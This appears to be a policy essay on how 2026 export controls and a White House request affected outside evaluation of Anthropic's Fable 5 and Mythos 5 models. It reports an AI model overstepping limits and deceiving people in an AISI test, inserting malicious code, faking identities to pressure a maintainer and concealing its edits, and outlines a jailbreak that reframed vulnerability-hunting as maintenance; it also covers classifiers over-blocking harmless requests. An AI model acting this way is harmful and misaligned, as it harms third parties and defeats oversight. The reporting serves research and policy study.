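China's commerce ministry also cites misuse, according to Xinhua, particularly the use of AI-generated malicious code against sensitive systems. The Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times put more weight on preventing core technology from leaving the country, and argue that companies will still be able to export restricted items if they follow the rules. A government that wants to keep a commercial lead has less reason to make exceptions for safety researchers than one mainly worried about misuse.

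A licence requirement helps prevent theft only indirectly, by limiting the number of places that hold a copy of the weights and setting security standards for them. This is a good reason to control the shipping of closed weights to foreign servers, but a much weaker reason to stop a foreign researcher from running experiments on a server that the company already protects. BIS's waiver for employees shows that it recognised this difference, at least for permanent staff.

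The security argument applies even more strongly to open models, because a developer who publishes weights gives them to everyone, including the terrorist group. BIS still exempted open models because it judged that the best of them were weaker than the best closed ones, and that for the time being the benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks. The benefits it listed included the work of "small, independent research groups" on safety and on defences against AI risks, and the ability of governments and independent researchers to assess the models themselves.

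So BIS accepted its critics' main argument, that outside safety research depends on open weights, but only for models that were behind the frontier. It also promised to keep watching the risks from open models, and it could have withdrawn the exemption if those models had caught up. The case for an exemption is weakest for models that can do serious harm, which are also the models that safety researchers most want to examine.

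If China stopped open releases, interpretability work on small, older models would continue, since nobody can recall the copies already on researchers' computers, and Llama and Gemma would remain available. A group testing whether a finding about Llama also holds for models from other developers would lose more, since Qwen is one of the few large model families it can use for the comparison.

Research on the abilities of the newest models would suffer most. A model that cannot plan a long deception is of little use for studying how models plan them, so researchers need models that are fairly capable as well as convenient. American companies could fill the gap by publishing the weights of stronger models, but they would do so for commercial reasons and could stop at any time.

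Neither government made special provision for a company that wants to share weights with outside researchers but thinks publishing them is too dangerous. In 2023, Meta released its first Llama model this way, to researchers who applied for access. The US rule required no licence for weights that anyone could download, but weights shared only with selected researchers are not published. For a model above the threshold, BIS would have required a licence to send such weights to a Swiss university, and would have refused it by default.

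## The June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The American and Chinese rules on weights left foreign researchers free to query closed models, but the Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026 required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The requirement lasted 18 days, during which every customer lost both models because the company could not sort its users by nationality. This is the most direct example of how an enforced export control on an AI model affects outside research. But the order came three days after the models' release, so it can have interrupted few long projects, and most of the people who complained publicly were security professionals rather than evaluators.

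### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anyone could use Fable 5, which had classifiers to block dangerous requests about hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of partners in Project Glasswing could use it. Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for giving selected organisations its strongest models so they can find and fix flaws in important software.

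A source close to Anthropic said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the company had told the government about the planned release several times and that officials had not objected. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials about a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. According to Anthropic, at 1 p.m. on 12 June the government gave it 90 minutes to take both models down.

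Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. It required the company to get an individual licence before giving any foreign national access, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's report, carried by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5, but Anthropic's other models stayed available.

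On 26 June Lutnick allowed roughly 100 companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5 again (Quartz, 2026). *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the second letter, which also exempted those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Fable 5 stayed offline. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew all the controls, citing BIS's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the two models (statement quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned the next day.

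### What Amazon's researchers found

A jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Katie Moussouris, the security specialist who helped narrow the Wassenaar controls, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 software with flaws, some publicly known and some planted for the test. The model refused a direct request to look for security problems, but did much of the same work when the researchers presented it as ordinary maintenance. They then needed several manual steps to turn the results into scripts for testing the repairs.

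Anthropic later confirmed that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Security teams use such code to check that a flaw is real and that a repair works, but criminals can use it as the starting point for an attack.

Officials considered the report serious. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said it showed a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access instead of dismissing the problem. An official also said the administration had spent hours on Friday trying to persuade the company to pull Fable 5.

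A source familiar with Anthropic said in Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) that nobody had told the company of a national security threat before the 90-minute demand. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, called the jailbreak narrow and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things.

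Anthropic then tested that claim more widely. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the vulnerabilities described in Amazon's report. Anthropic asked eight models to demonstrate the exploit, and all of them succeeded, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. This is strong evidence that the results in the report gave attackers little new, but weaker evidence about the technique, which might have produced something more dangerous if Amazon's researchers had taken it further. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the outcome, and outsiders cannot repeat the comparison exactly without the report.

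The day before the order, Epoch AI published *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which described a disagreement among outside experts about how far ahead Anthropic's models were. Anthropic had presented Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, as a huge advance in hacking ability, and Mythos 5 did modestly better than Mythos Preview on tests of that ability. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of such tests. Officials had reason to worry about the capabilities behind Fable 5's safeguards if Anthropic's description was right, but if the sceptics were right, the order removed Anthropic's models while a comparable one stayed on the market.

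Suspected Chinese access to Mythos may also have influenced the decision. The Washington Examiner (*Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access*) and other outlets covered a report that officials believed a group linked to China had gained access to the model. Anthropic said the White House never raised this with it, and *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that the account came from a single source. If the account is true, it would explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use and whose safeguards were not the ones Amazon had bypassed. It would also make Anthropic's comparison with weaker models less relevant, since the government would have been trying to protect the whole model from a rival state.

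Hoefer distinguishes between controlling a model because it adds to what an adversary can already do and controlling it simply because it has a dangerous ability. Anthropic argued on the first basis. The second covers far more models, but Hoefer thinks its critics dismiss it too easily, because no government can take back an ability once it has spread. Comparing a new model with everything else available worldwide also takes time and expertise. Anthropic published its full comparison 18 days after the order, but officials had to decide within about a day.

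That is a good argument for a short pause while experts check a serious report, but not for defining the pause by nationality, because a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. Export law let Commerce act within hours, but its restrictions depend on who is foreign, so the order on its face barred British testers without restricting American criminals.

### Whether remote use is an export

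Lutnick cited two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act provision, 50 USC 4817(b)(1), lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The EAR provision, 15 CFR 744.22, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China, Russia and Venezuela.

Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence use, but knows of no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreign person on that basis. "Is informed" letters normally cover particular buyers, often as a first step towards a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Lutnick's letter did not name any military intelligence use. A tester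 at AISI works for an allied government, so Commerce would have had to argue that her access might benefit a hostile one.

Neither provision helps Commerce unless using a model counts as exporting it. Somebody who uses Fable 5 never sees the model's weights, design or source code. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and the Harvard Law Review points out that BIS limited that term in 2016. BIS said then that even seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, because it may not reveal the technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS also considered remote use of software to be a service rather than an export. All three opinions were still on its website in June 2026.

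Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, giving someone unlimited access may be close to giving them the technology. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of distillation, so it would have had trouble denying that the risk is real.

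The Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, yet the EAR exclude object code from the deemed export rule. By the same reasoning, answering a question should not count as a release merely because the answers could be used for distillation. The comparison is persuasive for an evaluator, whose tests normally need far fewer answers than training a rival model would. It is less persuasive for a laboratory that collects millions of answers, but Commerce could control bulk use without cutting off every foreigner who asks a question.

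The Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the exclusion for published software, since so many people had access to Fable 5. This argument seems weaker because the public could use the model but could not obtain or share a copy.

A court might have settled some of this. Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company with developers in Canada, had been building Fable 5 into its product. On 23 June it sued in federal court in Washington to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion argued that no existing export classification covered access to a model on somebody else's server, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that it also accused the government of exceeding the Export Control Reform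 Act, among other laws.

Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. As in the encryption cases of the 1990s, the government changed course before a court reached a final ruling on its powers.

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS a clearer legal basis by letting it regulate remote access to items covered by the EAR. The House passed the bill in January 2026, and it was still pending on 30 June. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both treat the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this power in June. That inference is reasonable but not proven, because legislators sometimes confirm powers that an agency already claims. Even if the bill became law, BIS would have to show that the model itself was a covered item.

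Withdrawing the order did not remove the uncertainty for researchers. A company lawyer deciding whether a London evaluator may use a new model could find three old opinions saying that remote use is not an export and a recent letter that treated it as one. Lutnick withdrew the controls because of BIS's view of the risk and did not say that BIS had been wrong about the law. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish technical criteria, which evaluators could at least read, in a holding category of the control list for items that BIS has not yet classified permanently.

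### What happened to evaluators

Pre-release testing was complete when Commerce acted. Anthropic says the US government, AISI, several private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards. The order therefore mainly affected work on the released models, such as repeating the company's results or retesting the safeguards after a change.

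The order covered AISI's staff in Britain as foreign persons, and the permission of 26 June went only to American organisations. But AISI does not appear to have said publicly whether it lost access, kept it under a licence or had no tests planned for those weeks. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that keeping such models from safety institutes abroad weakens the evidence governments need in a crisis, but it does not describe any AISI test that stopped.

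Any interruption was short. Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran 122 attempts at hacking exercises on seven models, including Mythos 5, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI tested them with the developers' filters off, so it had deeper access than ordinary customers within four weeks of the order's end. It kept that access until September, when the US government asked companies to withhold models from British testers.

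The European Union may have lost more time. Chatham House reports that Anthropic offered it access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the order ended the offer within days. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The order can directly account for less than three weeks of that delay. It may also have made the later talks harder, but no public evidence shows how they went.

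Neither METR nor Apollo Research appears to have described any effect on its work. METR had tested Mythos 5 before the release, while the order would have covered Apollo, a London organisation, in the same way as AISI. Anthropic described the American organisations readmitted on 26 June as ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure, which does not seem to include AI evaluators. A small group such as the one in Boston would probably have waited until 1 July, whatever its members' nationalities. Anthropic could have applied for a licence for a foreign tester, but one that took a month would have arrived after the controls ended.

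Some testers had enough time to evaluate Fable 5 before the order. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), dated 12 June, put the model at the top of its leaderboards for FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. A fixed test with known answers needs only a few days of access, but studying a model's behavior over many weeks, or checking another group's surprising result, requires the model to stay available.

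Academic users lost Fable 5 along with everybody else. Academics from Johns Hopkins and a University of Maryland campus signed an open letter against the order, according to Defense One's *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic's AI model* (2026). The signatories argued mainly that software defenders needed the model. No academic appears to have publicly reported that the order ended or seriously delayed a study. Few would have had a study under way three days after the model's release, and many could continue with an older Claude model.

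The order had little effect on outside interpretability research, which relies mostly on open-weight models. Its main effect on interpretability would have been on any foreign researchers at Anthropic who studied the new model's internal workings.

The only statistics come from computer security, and they do not show a general collapse. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) of 8 July counted about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 organisations in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. These figures cannot isolate the order's effect, because other capable models remained available and organisations often disclose a flaw weeks after finding it. The total might have been higher without the order.

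### Anthropic's foreign staff

The clearest loss of research time was probably inside Anthropic. From 12 to 26 June, its foreign employees could not lawfully use either model without a licence. Axios reported that many foreign-born workers at the company needed access, but the order would not have covered those with green cards or US citizenship. Anthropic has not said how many people it had to exclude or what they were working on.

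Anthropic trained its new safeguard, a classifier, while the controls were in force. A British jailbreak specialist on the team would have been unable to test Amazon's technique on the model she was supposed to protect, a problem Rozenshtein warned of on 15 June. Anthropic still finished the classifier before the controls ended, so the order did not prevent the fix. The order may have slowed the work, but only Anthropic could say by how much.

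*Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export controls*, an online essay, asserts that Anthropic suspended its own use of the models as well as the public's, and that this held back research which Mythos had significantly accelerated. The claim about Anthropic's own use may be overstated, since Anthropic's statement describes withdrawing the models from customers and the order did not bar its American staff from using them. But if even some researchers lost access to their best tool, it would matter more to a company that uses its models for safety research than to one that only sells them.

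The 26 June exemption for foreign staff covered Mythos 5 but not Fable 5. Because the two share an underlying model, the exemption probably restored most of the access researchers needed. Someone testing Fable 5's own safeguards may have had to wait another four days.

Other employers also had reason to consider nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for developers and their customers, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to consider whether they needed internal controls to check AI users' nationality. A university that followed similar advice could end up asking a foreign doctoral student for immigration papers before letting her use a model that no rule restricts. There is no public evidence that a university did so, and the export controls ended before many institutions could have set up such a system.

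Nationality checks would also affect political opposition to the next order. American companies protested Commerce's June order because Anthropic had to shut out Americans too. If AI companies could reliably identify foreign users, a similar order would harm fewer people and might last longer, and most of the harm would fall on foreign researchers.

### Whether the ban discourages the next report

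Independent evaluators test models partly so that someone will act on their findings. In June the government acted within a day, and hundreds of millions of people lost access to a model because of a report that Anthropic and Moussouris considered minor. A researcher who finds a similar flaw may reasonably wonder whether reporting it will lead to a fix or to everyone, including her, losing access to the model.

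Unlike most researchers, Amazon had easy access to senior officials and did not need Anthropic's permission to keep working. An academic with an ordinary account relies on Anthropic's goodwill and may also use the model for her other research, so she has more to lose from being banned. She also has much less influence over how officials interpret her findings.

The consequences of reporting a jailbreak were unpredictable, as AISI's findings show. On 9 June Xander Davies, who leads its red team, wrote on X that AISI had built a jailbreak within a few hours that got Fable 5 to answer malicious questions. With two more days of testing, AISI extended it so that it sometimes worked for several steps of an automated task. Davies called this "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). From the public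 descriptions, this sounds at least as serious as Amazon's finding. Yet the government did not act for three days, and then reportedly acted because of Amazon's call, although AISI's post may have added to its concern.

If the response depends so much on who reports a flaw and to whom, researchers cannot easily predict the consequences of their own reports. Hoefer points out that CAISI already tests leading models before release but that no published standard specifies which findings should lead to which restrictions. On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the criteria he had used, the red-team reports behind the decision, and the names of any outside evaluators who had helped prepare those reports (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They had good reason to ask, but evaluators may write more cautiously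 or avoid the work if they expect officials to use their reports as legal evidence and legislators to ask for their names.

Commenting on such a report could also draw political attacks. After Moussouris publicly disagreed with the government, administration figures called her a "radical Democrat", according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). She had helped the Defense Department set up its programme for rewarding people who report security flaws, and had served on several government advisory boards. She continued to speak out, and nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the order organised by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security. People early in their careers might have been less willing to sign it.

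If a jailbreak report can close down a product, its developer has a reason to invite fewer outside testers or impose stricter confidentiality on them. The developer also has a reason to remove useful abilities before release, and several experts told Axios they expected this to happen. Stamos said the government had set a precedent against American models doing defensive security research.

The order could also improve reporting. According to officials, Anthropic got into trouble for dismissing a warning. Developers who believe that account will answer the next researcher more quickly, and many researchers have complained for years that companies ignore them. But the order also showed companies that a call to the White House may take a competitor's best model off the market, which could encourage exaggerated reports. Axios did not name the five other companies that called, so there is no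 way to know whether any of them had this motive.

There is no documented case of a researcher withholding a safety report because of the June order. Some evidence suggests the order did not deter disclosure. After its July tests, AISI publicly disclosed that Mythos 5 had acted against real people outside the exercise, and Anthropic published its own investigation. The finding was more embarrassing than Amazon's, and both organisations released it within months of seeing what Amazon's report had led to. But AISI is a government body with a public duty to test models, so its openness is only weak evidence about what a graduate student or a small company would do.

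### Anthropic's programme for jailbreak reports

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic announced a HackerOne programme where security researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks. It also planned a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. An outsider without Amazon's connections therefore has a clearer way to get a flaw examined and fixed before it becomes a political crisis.

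But Anthropic may share a private report with the government. In the same announcement, it promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to take part in the federal clearinghouse that a June executive order had created for security flaws. A researcher who submits a serious finding should now expect officials to learn of it. Sharing the finding is reasonable if the flaw could help someone attack a power grid, but it means that a report made through the official channel could still lead to another ban.

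Anthropic is trying to make the response more predictable with a scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposal has four criteria:

- Capability gain measures how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond tools that are already widely available.
- Breadth measures how many different kinds of attack the same technique unlocks.
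- Ease of weaponisation depends on how much skill and effort someone needs to turn the result into an attack.
- Discoverability depends on how easily others could find or obtain the technique.

Based on Anthropic's and Moussouris's accounts, Amazon's technique would score very low for capability gain, because weaker models matched its results, and fairly low for breadth. It might also score low for ease of weaponisation, since the researchers needed several manual steps. But it could score high for discoverability, because a programmer might make a similar request without intending a jailbreak. Anthropic had not published a way to combine the four scores, so a researcher could not yet tell from the scale how the company would treat such a mixed result.

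The first criterion also incorporates Anthropic's position in the June dispute. An official who thinks a dangerous ability justifies controls on any model that has it would not care that Kimi K2.7 has it too. The scale could still help if the government agreed to use it, because researchers would know in advance which findings might lead to restrictions. As announced, it governs only how companies respond and does not prevent Commerce from sending another letter.

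### The stricter classifier

Anthropic's new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extraordinarily strong. Moussouris had predicted in June that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would weaken the model for defenders. She seems to have been wrong about the fix but right about the effect on defenders, since Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

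Some of those errors are deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block a band of probably harmless requests, which it calls a safety margin, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier reaches only those requests and not dangerous ones. Fable 5 already had a larger margin than any earlier Claude model, and Anthropic believes Amazon's technique reached into it. By training the classifier to block that technique, Anthropic left researchers less able to do work that it considers mostly safe.

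When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, an older model. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argues that this hurts the organisations that most need help, because few of them will ever qualify for Mythos 5. She also believes every American developer now faces pressure to adopt oversensitive safeguards to avoid being singled out. Her company sells help with managing security flaws, so she has a professional interest in tools that find them, but Anthropic's own description confirms the basic drawback.

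The fallback also makes independent evaluation harder, and did so before the order. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, evaluated Fable 5 before launch, Opus 4.8 answered about 8 per cent of the tasks in its main index, so the score it published was a blend of the two models. If Fable 5 could solve 80 per cent of the tasks in a test, Opus 4.8 could solve 60 per cent, and Opus answered a representative 8 per cent of them, the blended score would be 78.4 per cent (0.92 × 80 + 0.08 × 60). That error is small, but Fable 5 refused almost every biology and cybersecurity question from another tester, Vals AI. In those subjects, outsiders using the public version learned a good deal about the safeguards but almost nothing about what the model could do.

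Out of caution, Anthropic had limited outside testing of dangerous abilities from the first day, and the order led it to tighten those limits. After the export controls ended, testers without special access still faced the stricter classifier. Anthropic promised to reduce false alarms but did not publish their rate in its announcement, so outside researchers could not tell how much of their lawful work the classifier was blocking.

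## The US request to withhold models from British testers, September to October 2026

In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AISI until the US government had tested them. The request reportedly restricted foreign evaluation without a published rule, unlike the June order, which lawyers could read and dispute. Within weeks the White House reportedly reversed its position. Customers kept their access throughout, but AISI missed the pre-release testing of at least one leading model, and it is still unclear how far the government was responsible.

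### From the launch of Mythos 5.1 to the reversal

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. They are the same model with different safeguards, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (Anthropic, 2026). Anyone could use Fable 5.1. Mythos 5.1's safeguards allow more work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, and Anthropic offered it only to "a set of U.S. organizations".

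About a week later, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, although similar American organisations had received access. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The British Cabinet Office replied that AISI had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, the previous week, ahead of its public release.

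On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the President on cybersecurity, had asked both companies to wait for American testing before sharing new models with AISI. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to the models launched on 22 September but does not establish whether AISI had tested any of them before then.

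The Telegraph reported the reversal on 11 October. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports, citing the Telegraph, that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied privately and that AISI could again receive unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Earlier reports had not named DeepMind, so the request may have covered more companies than they suggested. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters article carried by The Straits Times, also relies on the Telegraph. Reuters got no immediate response from Trump's representatives or the two companies.

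Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI got its access back after 17 days. The 17 days run from Politico's report, and the gap was 40 days when measured from the launch of Mythos 5.1. Neither Butcher nor Reuters names a model that AISI received afterwards, and a company that is allowed to share a model does not have to.

### Why Anthropic withheld the model

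AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that the institute had not had access to Anthropic's model. Nobody has confirmed the reason. Butcher writes that Anthropic held the model back because of the White House's instruction, while Politico reported only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the request so far.

Decent circumstantial evidence supports the government's role. A senior official told Politico that reviewing models first had been "our policy with every new frontier model", which suggests the policy was older than Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also wrote in its announcement that it was coordinating with the US government to give more partners access, including international ones. The dates fit less well, since Butcher places the instruction in September and AISI would have had to do most of its pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1 in August.

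Apart from the US request, Anthropic may not have wanted to give a newer model to AISI, which had left the internet connected during its July test of Mythos 5. Mythos 5 acted against real people during that test, and Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its containment and monitoring, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The restriction to American organisations cannot fully explain the decision to withhold the newer model, because Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 in the same way and still let AISI test it.

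AISI's work on GPT-6 Astra does not settle whether the government's policy or Anthropic's own concerns kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI. OpenAI could have shared Astra under the same policy if American agencies had already finished with it, but the two companies might also have differed because Anthropic acted on its own concerns. The government's policy seems the likelier main cause, given the official's remark, and the July incident may have made it easier for Anthropic to go along. If the incident was the main cause, though, the first three weeks of the gap resulted from a company's security decision and are not evidence about government restrictions.

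### What AISI could not test

AISI could still use Fable 5.1 as a customer, but that model's additional safeguards block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity, where AISI most needs to know what a model can do. According to Anthropic's system card, the technical document published with the model, Mythos 5.1 also powers Claude Security, a product open to all enterprise customers. A business could therefore benefit from Mythos 5.1's abilities through that product while AISI had no direct access to measure them.

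AISI might have checked one of Anthropic's more important results. In the company's simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of runs, compared with roughly 80 per cent for Mythos 5. Anthropic cautioned that the test does not predict real-world behaviour. An outside team could have looked for the same improvement in its own tests, and the result would have been useful before American organisations started using the model.

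The July test of Mythos 5 shows what the AI Security Institute (AISI) can find with deeper access. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions outside the limits of the exercise, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to press one of them into approving the code. When somebody publicly challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

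AISI was partly at fault. It had not told the model to stay off the open internet, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible within the permitted limits. But the model also misbehaved in some runs where AISI had set the task correctly. AISI's researchers later recreated the exercise in a simulation to find out why, and published the results on 23 October.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, found that the model's reasoning often concluded, for bad reasons, that its targets were simulated. This is a weak excuse for the July attack, because the model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when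 a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They saw similar results in models from other developers, which a company testing only its own models could not have discovered.

This research depended on a company's cooperation, but not on testing before release. Mythos 5 came out on 9 June, and the first unsanctioned action came 46 days later, on 25 July. A tester who received Mythos 5.1 on 11 October could have made a comparable discovery at about the same point after launch. In September, AISI mainly lost the chance to find such a problem early enough for Anthropic to fix it before anyone relied on the model. No one can know whether it would have found one. The reported request covered only new models, so AISI could probably go on studying Mythos 5.

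### The American and British arguments

The senior official gave Politico two reasons for the policy: the developers are American companies, and the White House wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models. The second reason is serious because a model unusually good at finding software flaws gives an advantage to whoever uses it first. American agencies that start early can repair their most exposed systems before more people learn what the model can do.

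It is a weaker argument for keeping the model from AISI in particular. A set of American organisations is already using Mythos 5.1, so a small team in an allied government adds little risk. Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, told the Guardian that AI companies' own security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. If he is right, an adversary could steal the model directly from the company instead of going through AISI. American officials had a better reason to worry about AISI after the July incident, when the institute failed to contain a model it was testing, but the official who spoke to Politico did not mention it.

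The Cabinet Office replied that the risks "do not stop at national borders" and that no country can deal with them alone. The July test supports this. An American model being tested by Britain's AISI attacked a project on GitHub, an American platform, and AISI alerted GitHub and helped it clean up. The United States benefited from having a second government examine the model. Britain also has its own networks to protect, and it cannot prepare them for model abilities it has not been allowed to measure.

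Both governments could get what they want if there were enough time. Under the executive order of June 2026, companies may share a model with the US government 30 days before a broader release. If American agencies took three weeks, AISI would have nine days, which is longer than it had with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. If they took all 30 days, AISI would have none unless the company delayed the launch. The harm to British testing therefore depends more on whether the first tester has a deadline than on who goes first, and none of the reports mentions a deadline.

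British officials were worried about more than one model, telling the Financial Times that they saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes fears in Britain that only Washington would review the most advanced models. If that happened, the public would depend on one government's judgement of its own country's companies.

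### Restriction without a rule

The White House had used informal requests before. In June, two weeks after the order to Anthropic, it asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI planned a limited rollout, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model".

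The government had no formal power to enforce its request. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the June executive order did not let officials approve or block a launch. The order also said the voluntary review process would not become a de facto licensing regime, but OpenAI's executives said in late June that the process did not exist yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. In August officials met technology companies to finalise a review of closed models, and TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the White House would ever publish the details.

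By July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) described the administration as dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. An official quoted in Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic's Most Powerful* said that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". That may have been right legally, but a company that had watched the Commerce Department take two Anthropic models offline in a day would think carefully before refusing the administration. Sina Finance's Chinese-language *OpenAI、Anthropic被要求在完成白宫测试之前不能* (2026) said the companies had to turn AISI away or risk angering the White House.

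A request is harder to challenge in court than an order. Lutnick's June letter cited its legal basis, so a customer could sue over it. The September request had no public text that could be tested against the statute. Outsiders could not tell whether it covered only AISI or every foreign evaluator, or when American testing would count as finished. The government could have answered a lawsuit by saying that it had imposed no obligation and that Anthropic and OpenAI had acted voluntarily. The plaintiff would then have had to prove an implied threat, probably with evidence that only the companies and the White House held.

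It is also hard to see who would have sued. AISI has no legal right to the models, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that Britain would need legislation to create one. The companies knew what officials had told them, but they had the most to lose from a dispute. The September request did not affect customers, so many fewer people had a reason to complain than in June. For the same reason, the request was much less damaging than the order, and most researchers would prefer it if they had to choose between the two.

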